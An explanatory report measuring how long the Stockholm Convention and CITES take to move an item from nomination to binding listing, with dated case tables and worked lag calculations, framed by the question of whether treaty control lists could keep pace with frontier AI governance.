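# How long treaties take to add an item to a control list, compared with the pace of frontier AI

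## What is a treaty control list, and when does its clock start and stop?

A treaty control list names the things that the parties to an international treaty have agreed to restrict. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants lists long-lived toxic chemicals. CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, lists animals and plants, and the United Nations drug conventions list drugs. Each list sits in an attachment to the treaty, called an annex, an appendix or a schedule depending on the treaty. Roughly speaking, the main text sets out what states must do about the listed items, such as ban their production or require an export permit, and the attachment names the items. Listing means adding an item to the attachment, so that the treaty's controls apply to it.

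Adding an item to a treaty's control list takes time because somebody has to propose it, experts have to look at the evidence, governments have to agree, and the decision then has to take legal effect. The delay has long mattered to people who work on pollution, wildlife or drugs. It now also matters to people who design treaties on artificial intelligence, because several of their proposals rely on rules that an institution would fill in or revise after states have signed. How long a listing takes depends heavily on which dates one counts as its start and end.

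### Why the list sits in an annex

The main reason is speed. Governments usually have to ratify a change to a treaty's main text individually, which often means a vote in the national parliament. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, a study of how environmental treaties develop, calls this route cumbersome and cites an amendment to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste that was adopted in 1995 but still had no legal force in August 2006. Ratification can also leave states bound by different versions of a treaty, since an amendment normally binds only those that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was amended this way four times between 1990 and 1999, and by late 2004 each amendment had fewer parties than the one before.

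The Stockholm Convention has both routes, so the contrast is easy to see there. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, a change to the main text takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that did. A change to the annexes that list chemicals takes effect for every party that has not declared in time that it cannot accept it. (A party can also reserve the right to ratify each of these changes individually.)

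A government that does nothing stays outside a new rule that requires ratification, but comes under one adopted through the annex procedure. Gehring makes this point about indifferent and inactive states. This difference probably accounts for much of the time saved, since most governments have no strong view about most chemicals.

Negotiators can accept this partly because annexes are supposed to be technical. IUCN (2023), the nature conservation union, told negotiators of a plastics treaty that annexes can hold the denser scientific and technical material while the main text holds the defined obligations. But decisions about annexes can also be political. As Gehring points out, whether elephants or whales belong on a list is a political question with financial stakes. Gehring thinks treaty-makers learned from this and, after the early 1970s, mostly kept the quick procedure for minor details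 and put important new duties into separate protocols that states must ratify. The 2001 Stockholm Convention does not fit this account well, because its lists of chemicals are central to the treaty but sit in annexes that parties can change by the quick procedure.

### From nomination to legal force

Most treaties of this kind have a secretariat to run the process, one or more specialist bodies, and a Conference of the Parties (COP or CoP), where member states meet to make decisions. Ulfstein, a scholar of international law, traces this pattern to environmental agreements since the early 1970s.

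The process starts with a nomination, a formal proposal to list an item. Under some treaties any member state can make one, and under others an authorised international body can too. The secretariat typically checks that the file is complete and passes it to a review committee of experts, which compares the evidence with the treaty's criteria. These may cover only the hazard, or also the cost of controlling it and the available substitutes. The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* page, for instance, describes a committee that screens the nomination, then draws up a risk profile, then evaluates possible controls. At the later stages the committee invites governments and observers to send information and has to wait for their replies.

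The committee then makes a recommendation, which has no legal force. But once experts from many countries have agreed that an item does harm and that a workable substitute exists, a government that still objects has to defend its own narrow interest openly. Gehring regards this as the informal power of expert assessment.

Member states then decide whether to add the item, a step called adoption, usually at the COP. Delegates look for consensus, which in practice means that nobody present formally objects, and many treaties allow adoption by a large majority vote if consensus fails. A recommendation that arrives just after one COP has to wait for the next. Governments commonly have a right to see proposed changes months in advance, so the real deadline falls well before the meeting.

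After a listing is adopted, the treaty's depositary formally notifies states of it. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a drafting handbook, defines the depositary as the state, organisation or institution that has custody of the treaty. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. Under many treaties, the waiting period before a listing enters into force starts with the depositary's notice rather than the vote, so a delay in sending the notice delays entry into force.

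The countdown is usually also the period for opting out. An opt-out is a state's right to exclude itself from a listing that would otherwise bind it automatically, which it does by writing to the depositary before the period ends. The binding date is the day the period ends, when the listing becomes a legal obligation for every state that has not opted out. A state that opted out can often withdraw its objection later, and then has its own, later binding date.

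Some treaties handle objections differently. Gehring notes that under the convention protecting the Baltic Sea, a single objection blocks an annex change for all members, while under the Whaling Convention, one objection gives the other members extra time to object as well. Both rules protect a state from having to obey a restriction that a competitor has escaped.

The countdown also starts from different events, as several clauses printed in the United Nations handbook show. For new annexes to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, beyond its original two, it starts with the depositary's communication. When the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, add a chemical to its list, their decision sets the date the change takes effect for all of them. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the countdown for a technical change starts when the head of the treaty's organisation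 notifies states that the change has been approved. Changes to the annex of the convention against terrorist financing still need ratification, so the countdown can't start until enough states have ratified.

Even the end date can therefore take some work to determine. According to the handbook, the Secretary-General has had difficulty fixing such dates. One recurring problem is a clause that requires acceptance by two thirds of the parties without specifying whether to count them at the time of adoption or at the time of acceptance, since the total changes as more parties join.

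### Five dates and a subtraction

Five dates are enough to describe most listings.

| Date | Event | Where one would look for it |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | First recognised evidence of harm or risk | A scientific paper or an official warning |
| t1 | Nomination | The proposal, as submitted to the secretariat |
| t2 | Recommendation | The report of the review committee's meeting |
| t3 | Adoption | The decision of the COP |
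| t4 | Binding date | The depositary's notice, or the decision itself |

The main measure is the nomination-to-binding lag, which is t4 minus t1. It breaks down into the time that experts take, the wait for a political decision, and the wait for legal force:

t4 − t1 = (t2 − t1) + (t3 − t2) + (t4 − t3)

The evidence-to-nomination lag is the period before the procedure begins, t1 minus t0. A few regimes also allow a provisional control, a temporary restriction that applies while the full review continues. Its start date needs a separate entry because the control can protect people long before t4.

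In an invented example, a laboratory links a solvent to liver damage in March 2001. A government nominates the solvent for listing under an invented treaty in May 2010, the review committee recommends listing it in October 2012, the COP adopts the listing in May 2013, and the listing binds states in November 2014. The nomination-to-binding lag is 54 months, or four and a half years: 29 months of review, 7 months of waiting for the COP, and 18 months between adoption and the listing becoming binding.

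If the clock starts at the first evidence instead, the same solvent took 164 months, almost fourteen years, and if it starts at the recommendation, 25 months. A critic of the treaty could quote fourteen years and its secretariat two, both using correct dates. The end point can also change. A news report would probably treat the COP's vote as the moment of control, which gives 36 months from nomination.

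The reasons for starting the clock at nomination are mostly practical. A nomination is a dated document, and the time after it is spent in the treaty's own procedure. The date of first evidence is much easier to dispute. For example, people may disagree about whether to count a weaker finding published in 1994 that nobody followed up. The early period also mixes different kinds of delay. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviewed 101 studies and separated lags within ecosystems from lags in society's response. Some harms take decades to become visible, and no committee can shorten that. Still, leaving t0 out altogether would make the treaties look faster than they are. In the invented case, 110 months passed between the evidence and the nomination, about twice as long as all the later steps combined.

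### Unfinished cases and unequal starting points

An average of completed listings leaves out the unfinished ones, which tend to be slow. Suppose three of a treaty's five nominations became binding after two, three and four years, and the other two are still pending after nine. The completed listings average three years. Counting the two pending items at nine years each raises the average to 5.4, which is still too low because neither has finished.

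Statisticians call such cases censored. The simplest way to handle them is to use the median, the middle value when the cases are put in order. Here it is four years, however long the two unfinished cases take. This works only while more than half of the cases have finished. The median also doesn't account for nominations that a committee has rejected or a government has withdrawn, which will never have a binding date, and it can't distinguish an item that is moving slowly from one that a few governments are blocking. Rejected, withdrawn and blocked items need to be counted separately and reported next to the lag.

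The same problem can make a treaty seem to be speeding up when nothing about it has changed. Of the items nominated in the last few years, only the quickest have had time to become binding, so a plot of completed listings by year of nomination nearly always shows short lags for the most recent years.

Lags are also hard to compare across treaties because "nomination" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In some regimes the expert work follows the formal proposal, while in others much of it is finished before anyone files one. If the experts in the invented case had done their 29 months of review before the nomination, the solvent's nomination-to-binding lag would have been 25 months instead of 54, even though the work took just as long. A fair comparison of lags therefore needs an account of what happens before t1 in each regime. The last stage, from adoption to binding date, is easier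 to compare across treaties, although it is often the least interesting.

### Why the question arises for AI

States that can't yet agree on which AI systems are dangerous might still agree to tell each other what they are building. A treaty could therefore begin with procedural duties, such as reporting large training runs, and later add substantive controls by listing particular capabilities, techniques or kinds of system as the evidence comes in. In Gehring's account, the conventions on air pollution, the ozone layer and climate change similarly began with auxiliary and procedural obligations, and states added most of the substance in protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a framework convention on AI, a treaty of broad duties that later agreements fill in. But they want it to contain specific obligations from the start wherever states already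 agree, because many pure frameworks have achieved little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which states report training runs above a set amount of computation before they begin, while a technical body can revise the thresholds and keeps a list of permitted techniques. Their treaty is far from purely procedural, since it bans the largest runs from the first day.

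A design that starts with reporting works only if listing keeps up with what it is meant to control. A solvent has the same molecular structure at t4 as at t1, but the term "frontier model" refers to different systems from one year to the next. It means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release, so a description that fitted the frontier at nomination may fit much more ordinary models by the binding date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects states to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that countries would have to renegotiate limits on clusters of AI chips continuously. If each change took as long as listing the invented solvent, developers would have four and a half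 years between the proposal of a control and the date it became binding.

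## How long does the Stockholm Convention take to control a chemical?

The invented solvent's four and a half years is about the shortest time that the Stockholm Convention normally takes to control a chemical. For the 25 chemicals that its parties have added since 2009, the median time from nomination to binding date is five and a half years. The quickest took a little over four years and the slowest twelve and a half. Even a chemical that clears every stage at the first attempt spends nearly half its time outside expert review, waiting for a conference, then for a formal notice, and then for a one-year countdown to end.

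The Convention took effect in May 2004 with twelve chemicals on its lists, including DDT and the PCBs once common in electrical equipment. Annex A lists chemicals that parties must eliminate, and Annex B lists those they must restrict. Annex C covers chemicals that form unintentionally, such as dioxins from burning waste. Annexes D, E and F set out what the review committee must examine, in that order, before it recommends a listing.

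### One stage a year

Any party can nominate a chemical. The nomination goes to a review committee of 31 experts from the five UN regional groups. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), the committee has met annually since the parties set it up in 2005. It usually meets in September or October.

At its first meeting on a chemical, the committee checks the nomination against the screening criteria in Annex D. The chemical must persist in the environment, build up in living things, travel far from where people release it, and harm health or the environment. Some criteria are numerical. For example, a chemical counts as persistent if more than half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil.

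The committee then draws up a risk profile under Annex E to establish whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. Initial evidence is enough at screening, but here the committee has to reach a conclusion. Most of the delays described below happened at this stage. If the committee agrees that global action is warranted, it prepares a risk management evaluation under Annex F, which covers the possible controls and their social and economic effects. It recommends a listing only after this evaluation.

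In practice each stage takes a year, because each one needs a new document. A drafter and a working group write it between meetings, using information sent in by governments, companies and campaign groups. The full committee then debates the draft at its next meeting. Members look for consensus but can vote, as they did at all three stages for the pesticide endosulfan.

The recommendation goes to the COP, which meets every two years, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the 2027 Meetings of the conferences of the Parties*. So far, the parties have listed every chemical that the committee recommended. They can't do so immediately, because the Convention requires the secretariat to send them the text of a proposed amendment at least six months before the COP that will consider it.

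After the COP decides to list a chemical, the depositary sends a notice of the decision. Article 22 of the Convention, reproduced in the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025), sets the binding date one year after that notice but gives no deadline for sending it.

### The shortest normal path

The schedule below shows how quickly a listing can go through if nothing goes wrong. It is calculated from these rules and habits and the meeting calendar, assuming a nomination in June, a committee meeting every October, a COP in May and seven months for the notice, about the median since 2009.

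| Step | When | Months added |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | June, year 0 | 0 |
| Screening (Annex D) | October, year 0 | 4 |
| Risk profile (Annex E) | October, year 1 | 12 |
| Risk management evaluation (Annex F) and recommendation | October, year 2 | 12 |
| Adoption by the COP | May, year 3 | 7 |
| Depositary's notice | December, year 3 | 7 |
| Binding date | December, year 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **54** |

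The Stockholm Convention takes 54 months, or four and a half years, to control a chemical. The committee's expert review takes 28 of those months, and the other 26 come after it. An AI treaty on the same schedule would need about two years for each listing even if it skipped expert review.

The schedule works only for chemicals nominated in even years, because COPs normally fall in odd years. A chemical nominated in 2020, for example, can get through its three stages by autumn 2022 and reach the COP in spring 2023. One nominated in 2021 finishes in autumn 2023, a few months after that COP, and has to wait for the one in 2025. This extends the wait for the COP from seven months to nineteen, and the total to 66 months, or five and a half years.

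That extra year also leaves room for delay. A chemical nominated in an odd year can go through a fourth committee meeting and still reach the same COP. If a chemical nominated in an even year needs an extra meeting, it misses its COP and has to wait two years for the next one.

### PFOA and PFHxS, date by date

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a fluorinated chemical long used to make non-stick coatings. The European Union nominated it in 2015, together with its salts and the compounds that break down into it. The committee took four meetings and completed its recommendation in September 2018. The parties adopted the listing at the COP of 29 April to 10 May 2019. The depositary sent its notice on 3 December 2019, and the listing became binding on 3 December 2020.

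The whole process took 66 months from June 2015. The fourth committee meeting did not add to this time, because PFOA was nominated in an odd year. If the committee had finished in autumn 2017, it would still have missed the spring 2017 COP, and the parties would still have adopted the listing in May 2019.

The process took longer for Japan. The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the depositary's running record of the treaty, shows that Japan declared on 12 November 2020 that it could not accept the 2019 amendments to Annex A, three weeks before they became binding. Japan withdrew its objection to the PFOA listing on 26 February 2025, almost ten years after PFOA was nominated.

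PFHxS (perfluorohexane sulfonic acid) is a chemical relative of PFOA. Norway nominated it in June 2017, and the committee adopted its risk profile in 2018 and recommended listing in 2019, without setbacks. The parties did not adopt the listing until 32 months later, at the COP of 6 to 17 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2022). The depositary sent its notice on 16 November 2022, and the listing became binding on 16 November 2023, 77 months after the nomination.

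The pandemic accounts for about 13 months of the 32-month wait. PFHxS was also an odd-year nomination, and the committee recommended listing it five months after the 2019 COP, so it would have waited about 19 months for a COP in spring 2021 anyway. The parties did hold a COP session in 2021, but they left the listing to the face-to-face session of June 2022. The depositary then sent its notice about two months sooner than usual, which reduced the net delay to 11 months. Without the pandemic, PFHxS would probably have taken 66 months, the same as PFOA.

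### Every listing since 2009

The table gives the lag from nomination to binding control for all 25 chemicals, counting a family such as "PFOA, its salts and PFOA-related compounds" as one. The UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) gives the binding dates up to 2020, and the later ones follow from the depositary's notices. Each lag is calculated in whole calendar months as if the nomination arrived in June of its year, in time for an autumn meeting, so it could be off by a few months.

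| Chemicals | Nominated | Adopted | Binding | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pentaBDE, chlordecone, hexabromobiphenyl, lindane, PFOS | 2005 | May 2009 | 26 August 2010 | 62 |
| Commercial octaBDE, alpha-HCH, beta-HCH, pentachlorobenzene | 2006 | May 2009 | 26 August 2010 | 50 |
| Endosulfan | 2007 | April 2011 | 27 October 2012 | 64 |
| HBCD | 2008 | May 2013 | 26 November 2014 | 77 |
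| Chlorinated naphthalenes, hexachlorobutadiene, pentachlorophenol | 2011 | May 2015 | 15 December 2016 | 66 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) | 2006 | May 2017 | 18 December 2018 | 150 |
| DecaBDE | 2013 | May 2017 | 18 December 2018 | 66 |
| Dicofol | 2013 | May 2019 | 3 December 2020 | 90 |
| PFOA | 2015 | May 2019 | 3 December 2020 | 66 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | June 2022 | 16 November 2023 | 77 |
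| Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | May 2023 | 26 February 2025 | 68 |
| UV-328 | 2020 | May 2023 | 26 February 2025 | 56 |
| Chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs) | 2021 | May 2025 | 16 December 2026 | 66 |

The median time to control a chemical is 66 months, and the range is 50 to 150. The median equals the time calculated for a chemical nominated in an odd year, partly because governments made 18 of the 25 nominations in odd years. Five of those came in 2005, the committee's first year. It isn't obvious why the pattern continued, but governments seem unlikely to have chosen the slower half of the cycle on purpose.

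Three nominations were still before the committee when it met in September 2026. Adding them to the sample and assuming they never finish leaves the median at 66 months.

However, the 25 listings amount to fewer than 25 independent observations. The parties adopted them at nine COPs, and chemicals listed at the same COP nearly always share a notice and a binding date, so one slow notice affects the times for several chemicals. The exact median therefore deserves less weight than the fact that 23 of the 25 chemicals took between four and six and a half years.

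There is no sign that the procedure has sped up with practice. The five chemicals proposed in 2005 took 62 months, and the three proposed in 2021 will have taken 66 when their listings become binding on 16 December 2026.

### Where the months went

The table breaks the lag into stages to show where the slow cases were delayed. The review column measures the time from nomination to the committee's final recommendation.

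| Chemical | Committee review | Wait for the COP | Wait for the notice | Countdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCCPs | 123 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 150 |
| PFOA | 39 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 66 |
| PFHxS | 28 | 32 | 5 | 12 | 77 |
| Methoxychlor | 31 | 16 | 9 | 12 | 68 |
| Dechlorane Plus | 39 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 68 |
| UV-328 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 56 |
| Chlorpyrifos, MCCPs, LC-PFCAs | 39 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 66 |

SCCPs are the extreme case, and almost all of the delay occurred in the committee. It agreed in 2006 to draft a risk profile for these industrial chemicals, returned to them at several later meetings, and recommended listing only at its twelfth meeting, in 2016. The listing then moved at normal speed and became binding 27 months later. Endosulfan was also controversial, but members voted it through each stage, and it went from screening in 2008 to a binding listing in 2012. This suggests that the rules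 did not require a ten-year review, though a vote does need a majority ready to act on the evidence it has.

A delay in committee does not always delay a listing, because listings have to wait for a COP. Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, and methoxychlor, an insecticide, both passed screening in 2019. In January 2021 the committee accepted the risk profile for methoxychlor but deferred Dechlorane Plus because it could not agree on the evidence of harm. It recommended methoxychlor in January 2022 and Dechlorane Plus eight months later, but both listings became binding on the same day. Methoxychlor was not listed sooner, probably because its recommendation came less than six months before the June 2022 COP, too late to give governments the notice that the Convention requires.

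The 2025 group followed much the same pattern. Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, fell behind in September 2022, when some committee members did not agree that its long-range transport would lead to harm, according to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin. The committee accepted its risk profile a year later. By then MCCPs and LC-PFCAs were a stage ahead, but the committee wanted more work on the exemptions for LC-PFCAs and on which substances count as MCCPs. It made its recommendations on all three in September 2024. Even a review without delays would have ended in autumn 2023, after that year's COP, so the parties would still have had to wait until May 2025.

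UV-328, which manufacturers add to plastics to protect them from sunlight, is the only recent listing to come close to the shortest path. It was nominated in 2020, and the even year was an advantage. The pandemic pushed the committee's autumn meetings back to January 2021 and January 2022, but the next one was on schedule in September 2022, so UV-328 passed all three stages in 20 months and reached the COP of May 2023. It took two months longer than the 54-month schedule because of a slow notice.

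HBCD, another flame retardant, took 77 months, almost two years longer than the shortest path. Norway nominated it in 2008, but the committee did not find that it met the screening criteria until its fifth meeting, in 2009, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Request for Annex E information on hexabromocyclododecane (HBCD)*. Without delays, a chemical nominated in 2008 would have reached the COP in 2011, but HBCD did not reach it until 2013.

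### The depositary's notice, and when chlorpyrifos becomes binding

The wait for the notice is easy to overlook because it involves no decision, and it causes mistakes about binding dates. Measured from the last day of each COP, it has ranged from 110 days in 2009 to 290 days after the May 2023 COP, with a median of 207.

Some accounts give 9 October 2026 as the date the listing of chlorpyrifos becomes binding, and others give 16 December 2026. The Stockholm Convention secretariat warns that only the depositary can make official statements about the status of amendments, and the depositary's notices settle the question. At the COP of 28 April to 9 May 2025, the parties took four decisions that changed Annex A, and the depositary sent them out in two batches.

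- The notice of 9 October 2025, the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), covers one decision, which added an exemption to the existing listing of UV-328.
- The notice of 16 December 2025, which is also titled United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), covers the three decisions that list chlorpyrifos, MCCPs and LC-PFCAs.

The one-year period for chlorpyrifos therefore started on 16 December 2025, and the listing becomes binding on 16 December 2026. The October date probably comes from assuming that the first notice after the COP covered all the parties' decisions there.

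The reason the notice takes months is less clear. Each notice carries the full text of the decisions in six languages, so length may well matter. The October notice contains a few lines on aircraft parts in each language. The December notice, which took 68 days longer, sets out detailed conditions for dozens of uses, down to which insects farmers may still spray for on particular crops. But the August 2009 notice covered nine chemicals and was the fastest of all. The depositary later had to correct the Chinese text of those amendments, though it is unclear whether haste was a factor. The speed of the 2009 notice is the main reason controls on four chemicals became binding in 50 months, less than the shortest normal path.

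### What governments do with the final year

The Convention fixes the length of only one part of the procedure, the one-year countdown before a listing becomes binding, and governments tend to use all of it. Six parties opted out of one or more of the listings that became binding on 26 February 2025. Singapore did so in December 2024, and the other five (the United Kingdom, Thailand, the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia) notified the depositary in the final week, between 19 and 25 February.

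Even a year is too short for some parties to put a listing into domestic law. On 24 November 2014, two days before the HBCD listing became binding, the European Union told the depositary that it could not yet accept it because its own legislation wasn't ready. It expected to comply by 21 August 2015. That August it asked for more time, again because of internal procedures, and it accepted the listing on 22 April 2016, seventeen months after the binding date for other parties. The delay came from turning an international decision into domestic rules, not from a change of mind about the chemical, so a shorter period might lead more parties to opt out.

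### Decabromodiphenyl ethane

In the newest nominations, Norway has proposed decabromodiphenyl ethane (DBDPE), a brominated flame retardant widely used in plastics, and the European Union has proposed another, TBPH. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* explains that, as first-time nominations, both faced only the Annex D screening at the committee's meeting in Rome on 21 to 25 September 2026. The agenda in the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* lists them alongside a nomination of brominated dioxins that the committee had deferred the year before.

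If DBDPE passed screening at that meeting, the committee can consider its risk profile in autumn 2027 and its risk management evaluation in autumn 2028. The next COP, in Panama on 19 to 30 April 2027, is therefore too early to list it. The following COP should be in spring 2029 if the parties keep meeting every two years. If that COP ends in mid-May and the notice takes the median 207 days, the depositary would notify parties in early December 2029 and the listing would become binding in early December 2030.

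This is the 54-month path again, since 2026 is an even year. A notice as fast as the one in 2009 would bring the binding date forward to about the end of August 2030, and one as slow as the notice after the 2023 COP would push it back to late February 2031. The committee could cause a longer delay than the depositary. If it deferred screening in September 2026, or needs an extra meeting at either of the later stages, DBDPE will miss the 2029 COP. The parties could then adopt the listing in spring 2031 at the earliest, with a binding date around the end of 2032.

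## How long does CITES take to protect a species?

CITES takes about eight months to turn a nomination into a binding listing, compared with a median of 66 months under the Stockholm Convention. This rarely varies, because the treaty fixes nearly every interval in days. However, parties normally consider nominations only at a conference held every three years or so, and no government has to nominate a species. When scientists classed a species as threatened before CITES listed it, the listing followed about a decade later on average. Many species classed as threatened are still unlisted.

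### Three appendices

CITES took effect in 1975 and has 185 parties. It covers only international trade, so a listing doesn't stop anyone from hunting a species or selling it within a country. The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973, text from the Centre for International Law) has three appendices.

- Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. Each shipment needs both an export and an import permit, and the importing state must be satisfied that the purpose is not mainly commercial.
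- Appendix II is for species that could become threatened if trade went uncontrolled, and for species that inspectors might confuse with them. Commercial trade can continue, but the exporting state has to find that it will not harm the species' survival.
- Appendix III is for species that one country already protects and wants other countries' help in controlling.

In 2020, Appendix II covered about 34,500 species, compared with 1,000 in Appendix I and 200 in Appendix III, according to *CITES and the Zoonotic Disease Content in International Wildlife Trade*.

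### From nomination to binding date in 251 days

Under Article XV of the treaty, only a party can nominate a species for Appendix I or II, and its proposal must reach the secretariat at least 150 days before the Conference of the Parties meets. The secretariat consults the other parties and interested bodies, and passes on their responses at least 30 days before the meeting. Adoption requires two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The listing becomes binding 90 days after the meeting.

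During those 90 days, any party can opt out by entering a reservation. The other parties then treat that party as a non-member for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation.

The okapi, a forest relative of the giraffe, illustrates the timetable. The Democratic Republic of the Congo proposed it for Appendix I in time for CoP20, held in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025. The day counts below start from the proposal deadline given in the CITES Secretariat's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025).

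| Date | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Deadline for nominations | 0 |
| 4 July 2025 | Secretariat circulates the list of nominations | 7 |
| 24 November 2025 | CoP20 opens | 150 |
| 29 November 2025 | The Congolese delegation presents the proposal | 155 |
| 5 December 2025 | CoP20 closes, having adopted the listing | 161 |
| 9 January 2026 | Secretariat announces the amendments | 196 |
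| 5 March 2026 | Binding date | 251 |
| 29 June 2026 | The European Union's own list changes | 367 |

The process therefore took 251 days, or a little over eight months, from nomination to binding protection. That counts 150 days before the meeting, 11 days of meeting and 90 days after it. The true figure is slightly higher if the Congolese government filed early, but a government gains nothing by doing so.

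The 90 days run from the last day of the meeting, according to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026), so the announcement on 9 January did not affect the binding date. CITES amendments therefore become binding three months after adoption, compared with about nineteen months under the Stockholm Convention, where the countdown starts only after the depositary's notice.

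The rest of the difference comes from expert review, much of which happens before a CITES proposal is filed. The government puts the biological and trade data into its proposal before filing it, and outside experts comment during the 150 days. The eight months leave out that earlier work, so they understate how long CITES takes.

Parties can also choose a later binding date. According to RVO's *CoP20 species changes* (2026), a notice from the Dutch government's enterprise agency, the Samarkand listing of four water frogs takes effect on 5 June 2027, 708 days after the nomination deadline. A party can offer such a delay as a concession. After a committee in Samarkand voted down a listing for six sea cucumbers, Monaco proposed bringing it back with a 24-month delay, but the parties rejected it again, by 72 votes to 59.

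Ninety days is a short time to change domestic law. RVO expected the European Union to update its species list in mid-May 2026. The change took effect on 29 June, according to Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Neue CITES-Handelsvorschriften ab dem 29. Juni 2026 in Kraft* (2026), a notice from a German regional authority. The okapi therefore entered EU law a year and two days after the nomination deadline. Canada finds the deadline for domestic law harder to meet, because each new listing needs public consultation and parliamentary approval. As a result, it always enters reservations, according to *Canada and the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*. The paper raises the concern that dealers could use the country to stockpile newly listed wildlife.

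### The wait for the next conference

The table covers the last five CoPs. The dates up to CoP19 come from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the International Trade in Endangered Species* (2024), the British government's official record. The intervals and lags are calculated from the dates, and each lag starts on the last day a government could nominate a species.

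| Meeting | Held | Months since the previous opening | Binding date | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP16, Bangkok | 3–14 March 2013 | not calculated | 12 June 2013 | 251 |
| CoP17, Johannesburg | 24 September–4 October 2016 | 43 | 2 January 2017 | 250 |
| CoP18, Geneva | 17–28 August 2019 | 35 | 26 November 2019 | at least 316 |
| CoP19, Panama City | 14–25 November 2022 | 39 | 23 February 2023 | 251 |
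| CoP20, Samarkand | 24 November–5 December 2025 | 36 | 5 March 2026 | 251 |

CoP18, the 18th conference of CITES members, is the exception because it was postponed from May to August 2019. The secretariat had already circulated the proposals to protect species on 14 January, so those adopted took at least ten months to come into force.

The treaty calls for a meeting at least every two years unless the parties decide otherwise, and at first they met roughly that often. *Dates and Places of CITES Meetings* (Animal Legal & Historical Center, 2014) lists meetings 23 to 27 months apart between 1979 and 1989. Since 2013 the average gap has been 38 months, about 50% longer.

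A longer gap doesn't change the nomination-to-binding lag at all, since the 150 and 90 days stay the same. It lengthens the wait before nomination. Suppose that evidence about a species appears at a random moment in a three-year cycle. The next deadline is then anywhere from 0 to 36 months away, with every value equally likely, so the average wait is 18 months. The procedure adds about eight:

average time from evidence to binding date = 36/2 + 8 = 26 months

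A listing takes from 8 months, if the evidence arrives just before a deadline, to 44 months, if it arrives just after one. A study published in July 2025, a week after the Samarkand deadline, can't lead to a listing until CoP21, which Panama will host in 2028. If that meeting is also in November, the listing would become binding in early 2029.

The calculation assumes that all cycles are the same length, but they vary. A random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the exact average wait is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total. For the four gaps in the table, this gives 19.2 months, only slightly more than half the average gap. Preparation time has a larger effect. If a government needs six months to gather data and consult its neighbours, the average rises from 26 months to 32. Even this assumes that some government starts work as soon as the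 evidence appears.

If a proposal is voted down, the species has to wait for the next conference. This nearly happened in Samarkand to guggul, a shrubby tree that people tap for its resin. The European Union had nominated it for Appendix II, and a committee rejected the proposal after India and others objected. On the last day, Pakistan got the debate reopened and offered to exempt finished products packaged for retail sale. The amended proposal passed by 79 votes to 39, with 15 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). Excluding abstentions, 66.9% voted in favour, just over the two-thirds required. If one government had switched its vote from yes to no, the proposal would have failed and guggul would have had to wait until 2028. Most proposals do pass, though. Parties adopted 46 of the 52 at CoP19.

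### How long threatened species have waited

In February 2019, Eyal Frank of the University of Chicago and David Wilcove of Princeton published *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* in *Science*. They studied 958 species that are endangered by international trade according to the Red List, IUCN's catalogue of extinction risk, and compared when each was assessed for the Red List with when it was listed under CITES. Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) summarizes the main results.

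- CITES did not protect 28% of the species.
- Some 62% had either waited for a listing, for as long as 19 years, or were still waiting, for up to 24 years. This group includes the unprotected 28%.
- For 36%, CITES protection came before the Red List assessment.

The waits of 19 and 24 years are the longest. Princeton's announcement can make them seem typical, because it states at the top that two thirds of the species wait close to two decades or more. In the University of Chicago's *Hundreds of threatened species still waiting for protection from international trade*, Frank gives averages of about ten years for species that CITES eventually listed and about twelve years so far for those it had not. Weighting these averages by each group's share of the sample gives nearly eleven years, which is too low because the unlisted species were still waiting.

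Frank offers several reasons why more than a third of the species were on the CITES lists first. Many were probably listed because they resemble other traded species. Governments may also have known things that scientists did not, and IUCN lacks the staff and money to assess every species promptly. Frank and Wilcove found that nearly all of the most heavily harvested species already had protection.

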